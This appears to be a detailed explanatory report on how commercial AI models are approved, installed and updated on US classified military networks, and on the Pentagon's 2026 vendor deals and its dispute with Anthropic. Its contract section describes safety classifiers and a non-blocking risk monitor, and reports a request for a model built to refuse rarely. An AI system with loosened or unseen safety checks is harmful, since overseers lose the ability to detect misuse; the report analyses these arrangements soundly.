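Special access programs can protect Secret as well as Top Secret information, and some compartmented intelligence is only Secret. A Secret document from a special access program is within the Level 6 classification limit, but it can't simply go into an ordinary Level 6 service because most people who use or run that service are not on the program's access list. "Above Secret" is convenient shorthand for the information that DISA leaves to other policies, though some of that information is classified Secret and controlled more tightly than other Secret information.

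DIA manages JWICS and controls which systems may connect to it. Permission to connect is separate from authority to operate, which a responsible official grants by formally accepting the risk of running a particular system for a particular mission. A model could have authority to operate on isolated computers in a SCIF but be unavailable over JWICS.

### How this differs from Level 6

A part of the department must sponsor a Level 6 service before DISA will assess it. DISA's authorizing official can then grant the provisional authorization on behalf of the department's chief information officer, after which an official responsible for the mission decides whether to grant authority to operate. A provider that is about to change owners must give six months' notice so that DISA can review the risk and customers can remove their data.

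No public cloud guide sets out an equivalent two-step process above Secret. The table shows the usual arrangements, but individual agencies and programs can change them.

| | Level 6 | Compartmented intelligence | Special access programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public rules | DISA's cloud guides | Directives 503 and 705 | Manual 5205.07 and its implementation guide |
| Who approves the system | DISA's official, then the mission's | An authorizing official for the agency | An authorizing official for the program |
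| Who approves a company's facility | DCSA | Usually DIA, for defense work | Officials responsible for the program's security |
| Who may see the information | People with at least a Secret clearance and a need to know | People whom officials have also admitted to the compartment | People on the program's access list |
| Usual network | SIPRNet | JWICS | Often a separate network |

Organizations outside the Pentagon can also use Level 6 services. DISA's list of customers includes other federal agencies with Secret networks, separate networks for work with mission partners, and contractors who operate Secret systems for the department. With approval, contractors may also use a Level 6 service for their own general storage of Secret defense information.

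Compartments divide users much more finely. Two analysts may both have Top Secret clearances and JWICS accounts, yet only one is allowed to read reports from a particular human source. If both use the same model, it must receive only documents that the person asking is allowed to read. Engineers can run a separate copy of the model for each compartment, which is expensive for a large model, or share one copy and have other software check each user's permissions before supplying any documents. Officials who run a small special access program may well insist on separate machines. Level 6 services also have to respect need to know, but they usually have fewer formal boundaries to enforce.

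The difference between what the public can see about Level 6 and Level 7 is smaller than it first appears. Directives 503 and 705 and the special access manual, which contain rules for work above Secret, are all public. However, they were written for systems and rooms in general, and no public cloud guide collects them as DISA's guide does for Level 6. Approvals are hard to find at either level. DISA keeps a catalog of authorized cloud services, but noted in 2015 that people needed a department credential to open it, and services that only the department uses are not eligible for the public FedRAMP catalog. The public usually learns of an approval when a company chooses to announce it.

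### What an outsider can infer

The mention of IL7 in the May release is good evidence that the department wants commercial AI to work with information above Secret. Given how Mapes used the label, IL7 very probably means Top Secret, and the most likely network is JWICS, the department's main one for that level. Both are inferences that the department has not confirmed.

The label does not show that a model may read compartmented intelligence or special access material. Officials could approve a service for collateral Top Secret documents without access to any compartment, or approve it for one compartment at one agency. A press office might describe either arrangement as "IL7".

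It also does not show that any of the eight companies has the necessary approvals. Google's and Oracle's statements show that their cloud services had reached Top Secret environments, which makes deployment there more plausible, but approval of a cloud service does not automatically cover every model installed on it. A Level 6 authorization is not enough either, because the officials who approve systems above Secret make their own decisions.

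A company that says its model is "available at IL7" therefore leaves out the most useful details. A reporter or congressional staffer could ask which official granted the authority to operate, for what information, and on which network. The department might refuse to answer for a special access program, but it could probably say whether a model is approved for general Top Secret use without revealing much about the work.

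## How is a commercial AI model installed and updated on a closed network?

To put a commercial model on a closed network, engineers choose an approved cloud, check the model's files, move them onto the network, load them onto suitable chips, and connect the service to the network's login system and documents. Officials then test it and decide who may use it. Copying the files takes about an hour, but the reviews often take months and largely determine how old a model is when an analyst on SIPRNet can first use it.

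DISA's general cloud service rules govern the approvals. The engineering steps follow ordinary practice for disconnected systems, though a particular program might do them in a different order.

### Choosing a host

The model must run on a cloud service approved for the classification level of the data. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each have at least one service approved for Secret information. Amazon's page for military customers, *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, lists the AWS Secret Region as Amazon's Impact Level 6 service, and Microsoft lists Azure Government Secret as its own.

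| Company | Levels 4 and 5 | Level 6 | Above Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS GovCloud | AWS Secret Region | AWS Top Secret regions |
| Google | Google Cloud with Assured Workloads | Google Distributed Cloud | Google Distributed Cloud |
| Microsoft | Azure Government | Azure Government Secret | Azure Government Top Secret |
| Oracle | Oracle Government Cloud | Oracle National Security Regions | Oracle's "Top Secret" regions |

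The last column rests on the companies' own accounts, because DISA's scale stops at Secret.

Google's approval level varies by product. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* covers the company's main cloud and goes no higher than Level 5. That cloud uses software to separate government customers from commercial ones in the same data centers, which would not satisfy the Level 6 rule on dedicated infrastructure. Google's Level 6 approval is for Google Distributed Cloud.

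Approval of a region does not cover every service a company might run there. Microsoft keeps a separate list of the services its Level 6 authorization covers, and AWS shares its Secret Region catalog only through account executives. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a given region offers a service for hosting AI models. AWS also says customers may evaluate other Amazon services and accept the risk themselves, so even a complete list wouldn't show which services a particular military unit is using.

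The host also needs enough accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models. A commercial cloud customer who suddenly needs more can draw on a pool that serves thousands of companies. A Secret region has only the chips its owner has installed there, and during a crisis many headquarters would presumably want them at once.

### Checking the files and carrying them in

A model arrives as large files containing its weights, along with the software that runs it. Its developer computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Engineers compute the hash again after each copy and compare it with the developer's. A match is very strong evidence that nobody altered the file on the way, but the comparison can't detect problems the model already had when it left the developer.

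Some older file formats for storing models can contain program code that runs when a computer opens the file, which attackers can exploit. Engineers can avoid this problem by accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, Congress required a department-wide AI security policy that addresses such attacks in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Courtney also recommends a standard "AI Bill of Materials", similar to the parts lists that software makers already supply.

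The supporting software may well cause more trouble than the weights. A normal installation downloads hundreds of small packages from public websites. That can't happen on a closed network, so engineers have to collect everything beforehand, including the drivers for the accelerators, and scan it for malware and known flaws. A sensible team would then test the whole installation on a disconnected machine, because one missing package could mean repeating the transfer process. Approval of the cloud doesn't cover all of this software, because DISA leaves programs that customers need to operate or configure a cloud service to the department's normal software approval process.

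Staff can move the files onto the closed network on a drive that an authorized person scans and carries in. They can also use a cross-domain solution, an approved device that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classification. Some of these devices physically allow traffic in only one direction. Moving files in carries little risk of leaking secrets, so the checks are mainly for malicious content.

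Filters that can check a spreadsheet for hidden programs can check very little in a model's weights, which are hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Reviewers probably have to rely on the files' hashes and their trust in the supplier. If they transfer the files on a drive, they ordinarily have to treat it as Secret once it has been connected to a Secret system, so they need a new drive for the next update.

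### A worked example

A model with 400 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, or 3,200 gigabits. Copying it over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes about 53 minutes. A connection a tenth as fast would take about nine hours, which is still far less time than a three-month review.

Memory is a tighter constraint. A widely used type of accelerator has 80 GB, so five of them would hold exactly 400 GB, leaving no room for the key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

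The size of the cache depends on the model's design. Take a model with 100 layers, in which each layer stores 8 "key" vectors and 8 "value" vectors per token, and each vector has 128 numbers of two bytes each. These figures are illustrative, since companies often keep the designs of their best models private. One token then needs:

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 100 layers = 409,600 bytes, or about 0.4 megabytes

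A 100,000-token collection of reports, roughly 75,000 words, would need about 41 GB of memory. Manufacturers commonly sell servers with eight accelerators, which have 640 GB in total. The model's weights use 400 GB, leaving 240 GB. That is enough for five requests of this size at once, or somewhat fewer because the software also needs memory. An eight-accelerator server is the practical minimum for this model and this type of chip.

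The amount of hardware needed depends on the assumptions. At two bytes per weight, the same model would take up 800 GB and need a second server. Newer accelerators have two or three times as much memory, so four of them might be enough.

A program that needs uninterrupted service must have at least two servers, so that engineers can try a new model while the old one keeps running. Power can also be a problem, because an eight-accelerator server can draw around ten kilowatts. A data center can easily supply that much, but a converted office on a base may not be able to.

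### Connecting people and documents

Engineers next link the service to the network's login system so it can match a user's hardware token to an account and a set of permissions. This is fairly routine, since other Level 6 services need the same link.

A model trained on public text does not include information from yesterday's Secret reports, so somebody has to supply them. The usual method is retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it generates an answer.

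To prepare for retrieval, engineers divide the documents into short passages. A second, much smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software saves these lists in an index. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It removes any the user isn't allowed to read and gives the rest to the model. Retrieval also saves memory. Ten passages of 500 tokens each would use about 2 GB of cache in the example, compared with 41 GB for the whole collection.

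The system has to check the user's permissions before the model reads any documents, because the model can repeat anything it reads. The index needs the same protection as the documents, and somebody has to update it whenever a document's access list changes. These details are easy to overlook in a demonstration, where every tester may have permission to read everything.

Engineers also depend on other offices to share data. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered military components to deliver catalogs of their data, at all classification levels, within 30 days. An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The order should help engineers find data, but Courtney notes that two services may still label and store similar records differently, which matters most when one service wants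 to retrain or test another's model.

### Testing

DISA advises customers to try their security settings in a realistic test environment first, because a setting that protects one system may break another. A cloud service on military premises needs permission to connect, even for a trial. One such permission, an interim authority to test, allows testing but not real use.

Engineers can check the installation by asking the closed copy and the commercial one the same unclassified questions. If the closed copy does noticeably worse, somebody probably made a mistake, such as loading the wrong version of a file. Similar results show that the model arrived intact, but testing whether it is good at military work requires military material.

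Courtney reports that the department's test manual requires the government to use test data that is independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well because its training data included the answers. But each military service sets its own standard for sufficient evidence. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

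It is reasonable for the Navy to test the model on turbines, but repeating the parts of the evaluation that would be the same for both services seems much less reasonable. Congress gave the department until June 2026 to set up a team to write common standards for assessing models.

### The two approvals

The department normally assesses information technology products without authorizing each one separately, but its chief information officer decided that cloud computing needed two approvals.

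The first is the provisional authorization, which applies to a particular service and never to the company that sells it. If an AI developer runs a chat service in Amazon's Secret Region, for example, an assessor doesn't have to examine the region's buildings, hardware and networks again, because the service inherits the region's compliance with the rules on them, along with any failings.

The chat service still has its own accounts, logs and program code. Many of the same security controls apply to these, so DISA requires a separate assessment and provisional authorization for the application. The developer must disclose the other cloud services it relies on, and the application may lose its authorization if one of those services loses its own. If the host has no authorization, the assessor examines it along with the application, but that doesn't give the host an approval that other developers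 could use.

The second approval, the authority to operate, covers one mission's use of the service. The official who grants it looks at what the customer controls, such as who gets an account and what information goes in. AWS gives customers a template for the security plan with Amazon's parts filled in, and the customer has to document the rest. AWS also says customers can skip a tour of its data centers. An official who decides the risk is too high may ask for extra protections before signing.

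Authorities to operate vary in scope. The department can designate a service for general use and grant an enterprise authorization, which any military component may rely on. If an official of a single component signs the authorization, only that component may use the service. The Army often needs more approvals, according to Courtney, because each setting needs its own assessment, and authority to run a model on its office network does not extend to equipment in the field.

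An open model could take a shorter route. If an Army unit copies the weights into an approved region and runs them on machines it rents there, nobody is selling the model as a cloud service. The unit would assess its own application, and its own official would decide whether to grant authority to operate. On a natural reading of DISA's rules, the model would not need a separate provisional authorization unless the unit wanted to offer it across the department.

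### What "approved" could mean in May

The War Department named companies but no service or mission, and DISA grants no provisional authorizations above Level 6. So neither of the two approvals matches Breaking Defense's report that the Pentagon "clears" eight firms, whose AI was "now approved" for Levels 6 and 7.

Some of the companies were also still finalizing contract details. Under the department's purchasing rules, a commercial cloud service outside government premises normally needs the department's provisional authorization before the contract is awarded. A newcomer can't meet this requirement at Level 6, because it needs a contract to get its building cleared. A company with no earlier classified work and no final contract is therefore very unlikely to have had a Level 6 service in its own building on 1 May, though it could have planned to use someone else's.

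Officials had most likely selected the eight companies and agreed, or nearly agreed, on terms. A headline can use "clears" as shorthand for that, but the word isn't evidence of a security finding about the companies' models. Amazon and Microsoft have Level 6 authorizations, but those cover their clouds. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) still wrote that the department "plans to integrate" the models, but the letter cites the same press release, so it adds little independent evidence.

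### Running a model without an outside connection

After the approvals, the provider's cleared US staff have to keep the model working without much of what a commercial service offers.

A model on a closed network can't search the live web. Google Cloud's unclassified authorizations cover "Enterprise Web Grounding", which lets its Gemini models base answers on web pages. Staff on a closed network can instead import news and reference material in batches for the model to search, but its answers will be only as current as the last import. A user who asks about this morning's events may get an answer based on last week's files with no sign that it is out of date, so it would help if the service displayed the import date.

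Even at Levels 4 and 5, DISA expects a service to keep working if the department cuts its internet access in a conflict. A copy of a model on a closed network must always work without the internet.

A closed network also prevents remote telemetry, the stream of error reports and performance figures that a commercial service sends to its developer. The reports stay in local logs, which cleared staff have to read themselves. If they can't solve a problem, they can try to reproduce it on the commercial version with unclassified text and send that example to the developer. This works for a crash that any long document would cause, but it's much less useful when the fault appears only with the classified material. Staff would then have to get a report reviewed before it could leave the network, or find a specialist with a clearance.

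Updates arrive in batches for the same reason. A commercial provider can replace a model overnight and restore the old one an hour later if users complain. On a closed network, staff have to collect the new weights and software, check them, move them in and test them again, so it makes sense to keep the old version on a spare server.

One advantage of the slower pace is that people use the same version officials tested, because a closed copy changes only when somebody installs a new one. Commercial chatbots sometimes behave differently from one week to the next without users knowing why. The disadvantage of slower updates is that known faults, including security flaws in the supporting software, stay in place longer.

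### A region, a rack or open weights

A military customer has roughly three hosting choices. It can use a model in a provider's Secret or Top Secret cloud region, put an isolated rack of equipment on a base, or run an open-weight model itself.

| | Provider's region | Isolated rack on a base | Open weights run by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | The provider's cleared staff | The provider, a contractor or the military | Government staff or their contractors |
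| Approvals | The host's existing authorization, another for the model service, then authority to operate | A new assessment of the installation, then authority to operate | Authority to operate for the application |
| Capacity | A large shared pool | Whatever is in the rack | Depends on where it runs |
| Updates | One installation can serve many users | Staff must update each site | The government decides when |
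| Main weakness | Useless if the link to the region fails | Limited capacity and local upkeep | Needs skilled government engineers |

The third choice is about who controls the model. It overlaps with the other two because open weights also have to run on someone's hardware.

A region is probably the best choice for most headquarters, because the provider has already done much of the work and can spread the cost over many customers. A rack product, such as Google Distributed Cloud, makes more sense where the connection is unreliable or where officials want a small program's data on separate machines.

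DISA doesn't let a company keep the approval for a cloud service when it installs that service in a shipping container. An assessor can draw on the commercial version's authorization when assessing the new installation, but has to reassess whatever differs, such as the hardware and the location. The purchasing rules let the department sign a contract for a private service on government premises before the service has a provisional authorization, but the service must get one before operational use.

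Open weights give the government the most control. A company can't withdraw a copy that the government already has, or change it without telling anyone. This fits the War Department's stated aim of preventing "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. But the government has to do the work that a provider would otherwise do, from fixing crashes to deciding when a new version is worth installing. It is also limited to models that developers release openly, which may be some months behind the best proprietary ones.

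A proprietary developer may prefer to install its model in a cloud region that it or a trusted partner operates. The model's weights are among its most valuable assets, and it cannot directly supervise a copy stored on a rack at a distant base.

### The 30-day target

In its January strategy, the Department of War called for the latest models to reach its users "within 30 days of public release" and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The strategy covers GenAI.mil "at all classification levels", so the target seems to apply to classified networks too.

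Getting authority to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, the three services Courtney examined. That step alone would take three to six times as long as the target for the whole process, and contracts and installation would add more time. The figure covers these approvals in general rather than Level 6 model updates in particular, but it gives a reasonable idea of the likely delay.

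The best public record of a delay comes from GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. In December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on the platform. OpenAI announced its plan on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). By mid-June, the ChatGPT launch was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). Both models went live on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and the department said more ChatGPT features would follow.

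ChatGPT took 203 days to go from OpenAI's announcement to launch. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch came after "months of security testing", though contract talks or engineering problems could also have contributed to the delay. This period isn't directly comparable to the target, which starts when a model becomes public and mainly concerns updates. A first installation should take longer than an update. But ChatGPT was installed at Level 5, where the provider doesn't need a separate Secret facility or staff with security clearances. A first installation at Level 6 could easily take longer, unless the company uses a host already operating at that level.

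DISA's rules on changes may also conflict with the 30-day target. A provider must give the department 30 days' notice before a significant change to an authorized service, and an independent assessor must examine the service again after the change. DISA can revoke the authorization if a provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk. If a new model counted as a significant change and the company gave notice on the day it released the model publicly, the notice period alone would use up the 30 days.

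It's not clear that a new model would count as a significant change. Under the definition that DISA takes from FedRAMP, a significant change alters the scope of the authorization or affects the boundary around the service. New weights in the same software on the same servers might do neither. A version that can also operate other programs on the network would probably count as one, because it needs new connections. Officials could save a lot of time by deciding in advance which kinds of update are routine.

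The January strategy instead set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that don't come from statute, and directed officials to make more use of approvals already granted elsewhere in the department. Hegseth acknowledged the risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after somebody has run into them, and doesn't create a standing route for one service to accept another's approved model.

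That objection seems right. A waiver might get one urgent model through, but a developer that releases several models a year would need waivers repeatedly. The 30-day target looks unrealistic for a company's first model on a classified network, but achievable for a routine update to a service that already has both approvals, especially if the company shares the new model with the department before its public release.

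## Which companies' models run on the classified networks, and on what terms?

According to Emil Michael, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had replaced Anthropic's Claude in the Maven Smart System by September 2026. Claude had been the only frontier model in the department's classified work. OpenAI has published some of its contract language and reporters have described Google's, but outsiders have to infer most of the terms for the other companies from the department's general policy on AI contracts.

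### What each company supplies

On the day of the May announcement, Michael told CNBC that the department had sought out open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, according to DefenseScoop. This grouping is more useful than "eight frontier AI companies" because the groups keep very different amounts of control over what they supply. OpenAI keeps its weights private and can bargain over how a customer uses them. Nvidia gives up most of that control when it posts a model for anyone to download. Amazon may be supplying only the machines that run other companies' models.

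| Company | Main contribution | Model linked to the deal | Public evidence on classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proprietary models | ChatGPT | Michael named it as in use on Maven |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Proprietary models | Grok | Michael named it as in use on Maven |
| Google | Proprietary models and cloud hosting | Gemini | A contract for classified work, and approved hosting |
| Nvidia | Chips, software and open models | Nemotron | A press report that the deal centers on Nemotron |
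| Reflection | Open models | None named | No publicly released model when Senator Warren wrote in July |
| Microsoft | Cloud hosting | None named | Secret and Top Secret cloud regions |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud hosting | None named | Secret and Top Secret cloud regions |
| Oracle | Cloud hosting | None named | Secret and Top Secret cloud regions |

Several of these companies could help produce a single answer on a classified network. For example, an OpenAI model might run on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data center, while the analyst sees only Palantir's software. The best public evidence of classified use comes from Palantir's product, but the department did not list Palantir among the eight companies.

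The table also shows that only some of the eight companies could supply a replacement if a leading proprietary model became unavailable. Two other developers on the list could offer another leading proprietary model. Nvidia could offer its open models, which would probably be less capable, and Reflection's usefulness would depend on what it eventually releases. The three cloud companies protect the department against the loss of a host, rather than the loss of a model.

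### Classified models before May 2026

Most of what the public knows about the earlier period comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Palantir was the partner for classified work, DefenseScoop reported. Anthropic supplied the model, while its partners and the department handled everything else.

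The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. At that pace, a company that began the process when the department announced the May agreements would finish around November 2027. This is only one case, and a newcomer can put its model in another company's facility while it waits, but the slow vetting may help explain why Anthropic's models were the only ones on the classified networks for so long.

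Of the four companies that won prototype agreements in mid-2025, only Anthropic had models in classified workflows when GenAI.mil launched that December. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, that the military used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The sourcing is indirect, but the account fits what the court found about Claude's place in the department's systems.

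The others followed within about two months of one another. In February xAI reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems, according to an Axios report that Warren cites. OpenAI's agreement came a few days later and Google's in late April. The May announcement therefore included several existing deals. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's arrival on the classified networks had paved the way for the other companies.

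### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions its software may support. Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had unlawfully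 retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation under the first law was invalid. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would.

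### Moving off Claude

In early March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. They missed the deadline, but on 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. Michael expected to finish by the end of the month.

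Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of a BBC story, reported in the first week of October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. It had planned to stop by the end of August. A Korean account of the same story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several different systems and puts it at about two months, though five weeks seems closer. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

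These accounts agree that Claude left the department's ordinary classified systems by early October, and that is very probably true. It is less certain that the change went smoothly. Michael did not say what his 90% figure measured, and moving 90% of systems could be a very different amount of work from moving 90% of users. He ran the migration, and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had reasons to describe the change as easy.

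Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic". Even if they did, this is weak evidence about which company makes the better model, because the users may well have compared a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. Models on closed networks are often months old, and the department was unlikely to install new versions of Claude while it was removing the old ones.

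According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, a month after the designation. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 by late June. This suggests that other parts still had access, and it is unclear whether the October cutoff covered all of them.

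The appeal was still open in late November, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. A win for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back. The rulings decide whether the government may ban the company, and the department could keep buying from others even without a ban. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, accepted that the department may choose its own AI vendors.

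### GenAI.mil is a separate, unclassified platform

Officials tend to quote GenAI.mil's user numbers when they talk about the military's adoption of AI, including in the May release on classified networks. The platform is unclassified, so its numbers don't show how many people use a model on SIPRNet or JWICS.

James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). GenAI.mil had reached 1.3 million users by May 2026 and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September, Mazol also put the number at 1.7 million, out of about 3 million personnel.

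So the total hardly changed over the summer, perhaps because most people who were curious had already tried it. Mazol was counting people who "have used" the platform, including anyone who logged in once. He estimated that about half a million people use generative AI nearly every day. That is a better measure of adoption, but it was a spoken estimate, and Harper doesn't report how he arrived at it.

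Vincent reported that officials had planned to add Claude along with ChatGPT and Grok, which joined Gemini there in August, but the dispute ended the plan for Claude. The military version of ChatGPT is for paperwork-heavy jobs in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

A senior official put the number of "agents" on GenAI.mil at 100,000 in April, and the department gave a figure of "hundreds of thousands" in a release about a week later. Yet one official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents", and complained that the platform could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. This official pays for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The most likely explanation is that the department counts any chatbot with saved instructions as an agent, while the official meant software that carries out tasks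 in other programs.

Mazol also said the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs. He did not use the term Impact Level 7, but his statement comes close to officially confirming that the plan for work above Secret involves JWICS. Almost five months after the May announcement, he was still describing a future rollout. Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok by then, but apparently not everyone with a SIPRNet account had access.

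Limited computing capacity may slow this down. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that "we don't have the capacity" to put AI into everything, and that the department needs to choose models of the right size for each job. He was talking about the whole industry, but the shortage should be worse on a closed network, where every additional model takes up memory on a fixed stock of chips.

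### What OpenAI has published

Of the eight companies, OpenAI has given the most detailed account of its agreement. It wrote the account to defend a controversial deal and chose which clauses to quote, so the account is good evidence of what those clauses contain but weaker evidence of how the whole contract works.

OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of protections around a model. These include classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for prohibited content. OpenAI promises to run and update the classifiers itself and not to supply a model without safety training. But The Intercept has reported that the Pentagon asked the company for a model designed to refuse rarely. OpenAI's discretion would allow it to loosen the classifiers as well as keep them strict, and outsiders would not see the difference.

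OpenAI also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It does not say whether these people may read users' prompts or the system's logs. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but its staff would need to see at least the classifiers' results to do so. An employee who found a violation on a closed network could discuss the details only with colleagues who have a clearance and a need to know. The company could still act on the finding, but it could hardly explain its reasons in public.

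OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it does not claim a right to leave over a lawful use it finds objectionable. Its ability to withdraw therefore depends largely on what the terms prohibit.

OpenAI's contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This adds little to the rules the department already has to follow. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen it. But in the published text, only the department's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has a date attached, and it appears in a sentence about testing, not the one about human control. If the department rewrote the directive to require human control in fewer cases, OpenAI and the department could reasonably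 disagree about which version applied, unless an unpublished clause settles it.

OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require a copy on the weapon itself. This is right for a drone that has to pick its own targets after losing its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a data center could choose targets and send instructions. In that case the protection would have to come from the contract and the filters.

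The original surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added stronger language on 2 March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. Because the new language uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", people could still dispute whether it covers information on Americans that analysts find while looking for something else.

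The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This could limit OpenAI's use at Level 7, because much of the work on JWICS, which is probably the Level 7 network, is intelligence analysis. Under the February agreement, planners at a military command could use ChatGPT on JWICS, but NSA analysts could not unless the two sides have since signed a new one.

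### What is known about the other companies' terms

The Anthropic case is a useful comparison because the government did not dispute most of the company's evidence about how its models worked on military systems. Anthropic could not view the department's prompts or, once a model was in place, "access, alter, or shut down" it. Claude Gov came with a monitor that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons "a purely contractual limit".

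Anthropic had flat prohibitions but no means of checking whether anyone obeyed them, whereas OpenAI has narrower prohibitions, tied largely to existing law, and says it can check compliance by technical means. OpenAI argues that its terms give more protection, which could be true if its classifiers work well and its staff see enough to notice a problem, but the public can't test either condition. A prohibition that nobody can check still has some value, because military lawyers generally take contract terms seriously.

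The public account of Google's contract is third-hand. According to Fudan University, Reuters cited The Information as reporting that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. A Google spokesperson said the arrangement provides access to its commercial models under standard industry terms. If the report is accurate, Google has stated its wishes about these uses but left the department to interpret them.

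Less is public about xAI. Hegseth's January order applied to every contract for AI services, so the February deal for Grok presumably allows any lawful use. The day after the reported deal, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who had "never raised" such concerns. He may have meant xAI, but the remark does not show what xAI's contract contains.

The terms matter less for Nvidia and Reflection because their models are open. If government engineers run the weights themselves, they choose the filters around the model and can retrain it to refuse less. A license could still forbid certain uses, but the developer sees no prompts and would have no way to detect a breach on a classified network. Open models therefore suit a customer that doesn't want to negotiate with its suppliers about use. Michael told CNBC that open source was new for the department.

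The cloud companies usually don't decide how a model responds, but their administrators run the machines that process the prompts. DISA's rules limit who can be an administrator and what the company may do with the data. A cloud company could also refuse to renew its contract, which would affect every model in its region.

| Company | Who controls the filters | Can its staff see prompts or logs? | Can it refuse or withdraw? | Limits beyond "lawful" |
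|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own account | Not spelled out; cleared staff are "in the loop" | May terminate if the government breaks the terms | Intentional domestic surveillance; use by intelligence agencies without a new agreement |
| Google | Contract text not public | Contract text not public | No veto over lawful operations, according to press reports | Reported language on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
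| SpaceX (xAI) | Contract text not public | Contract text not public | Contract text not public | Presumably none |
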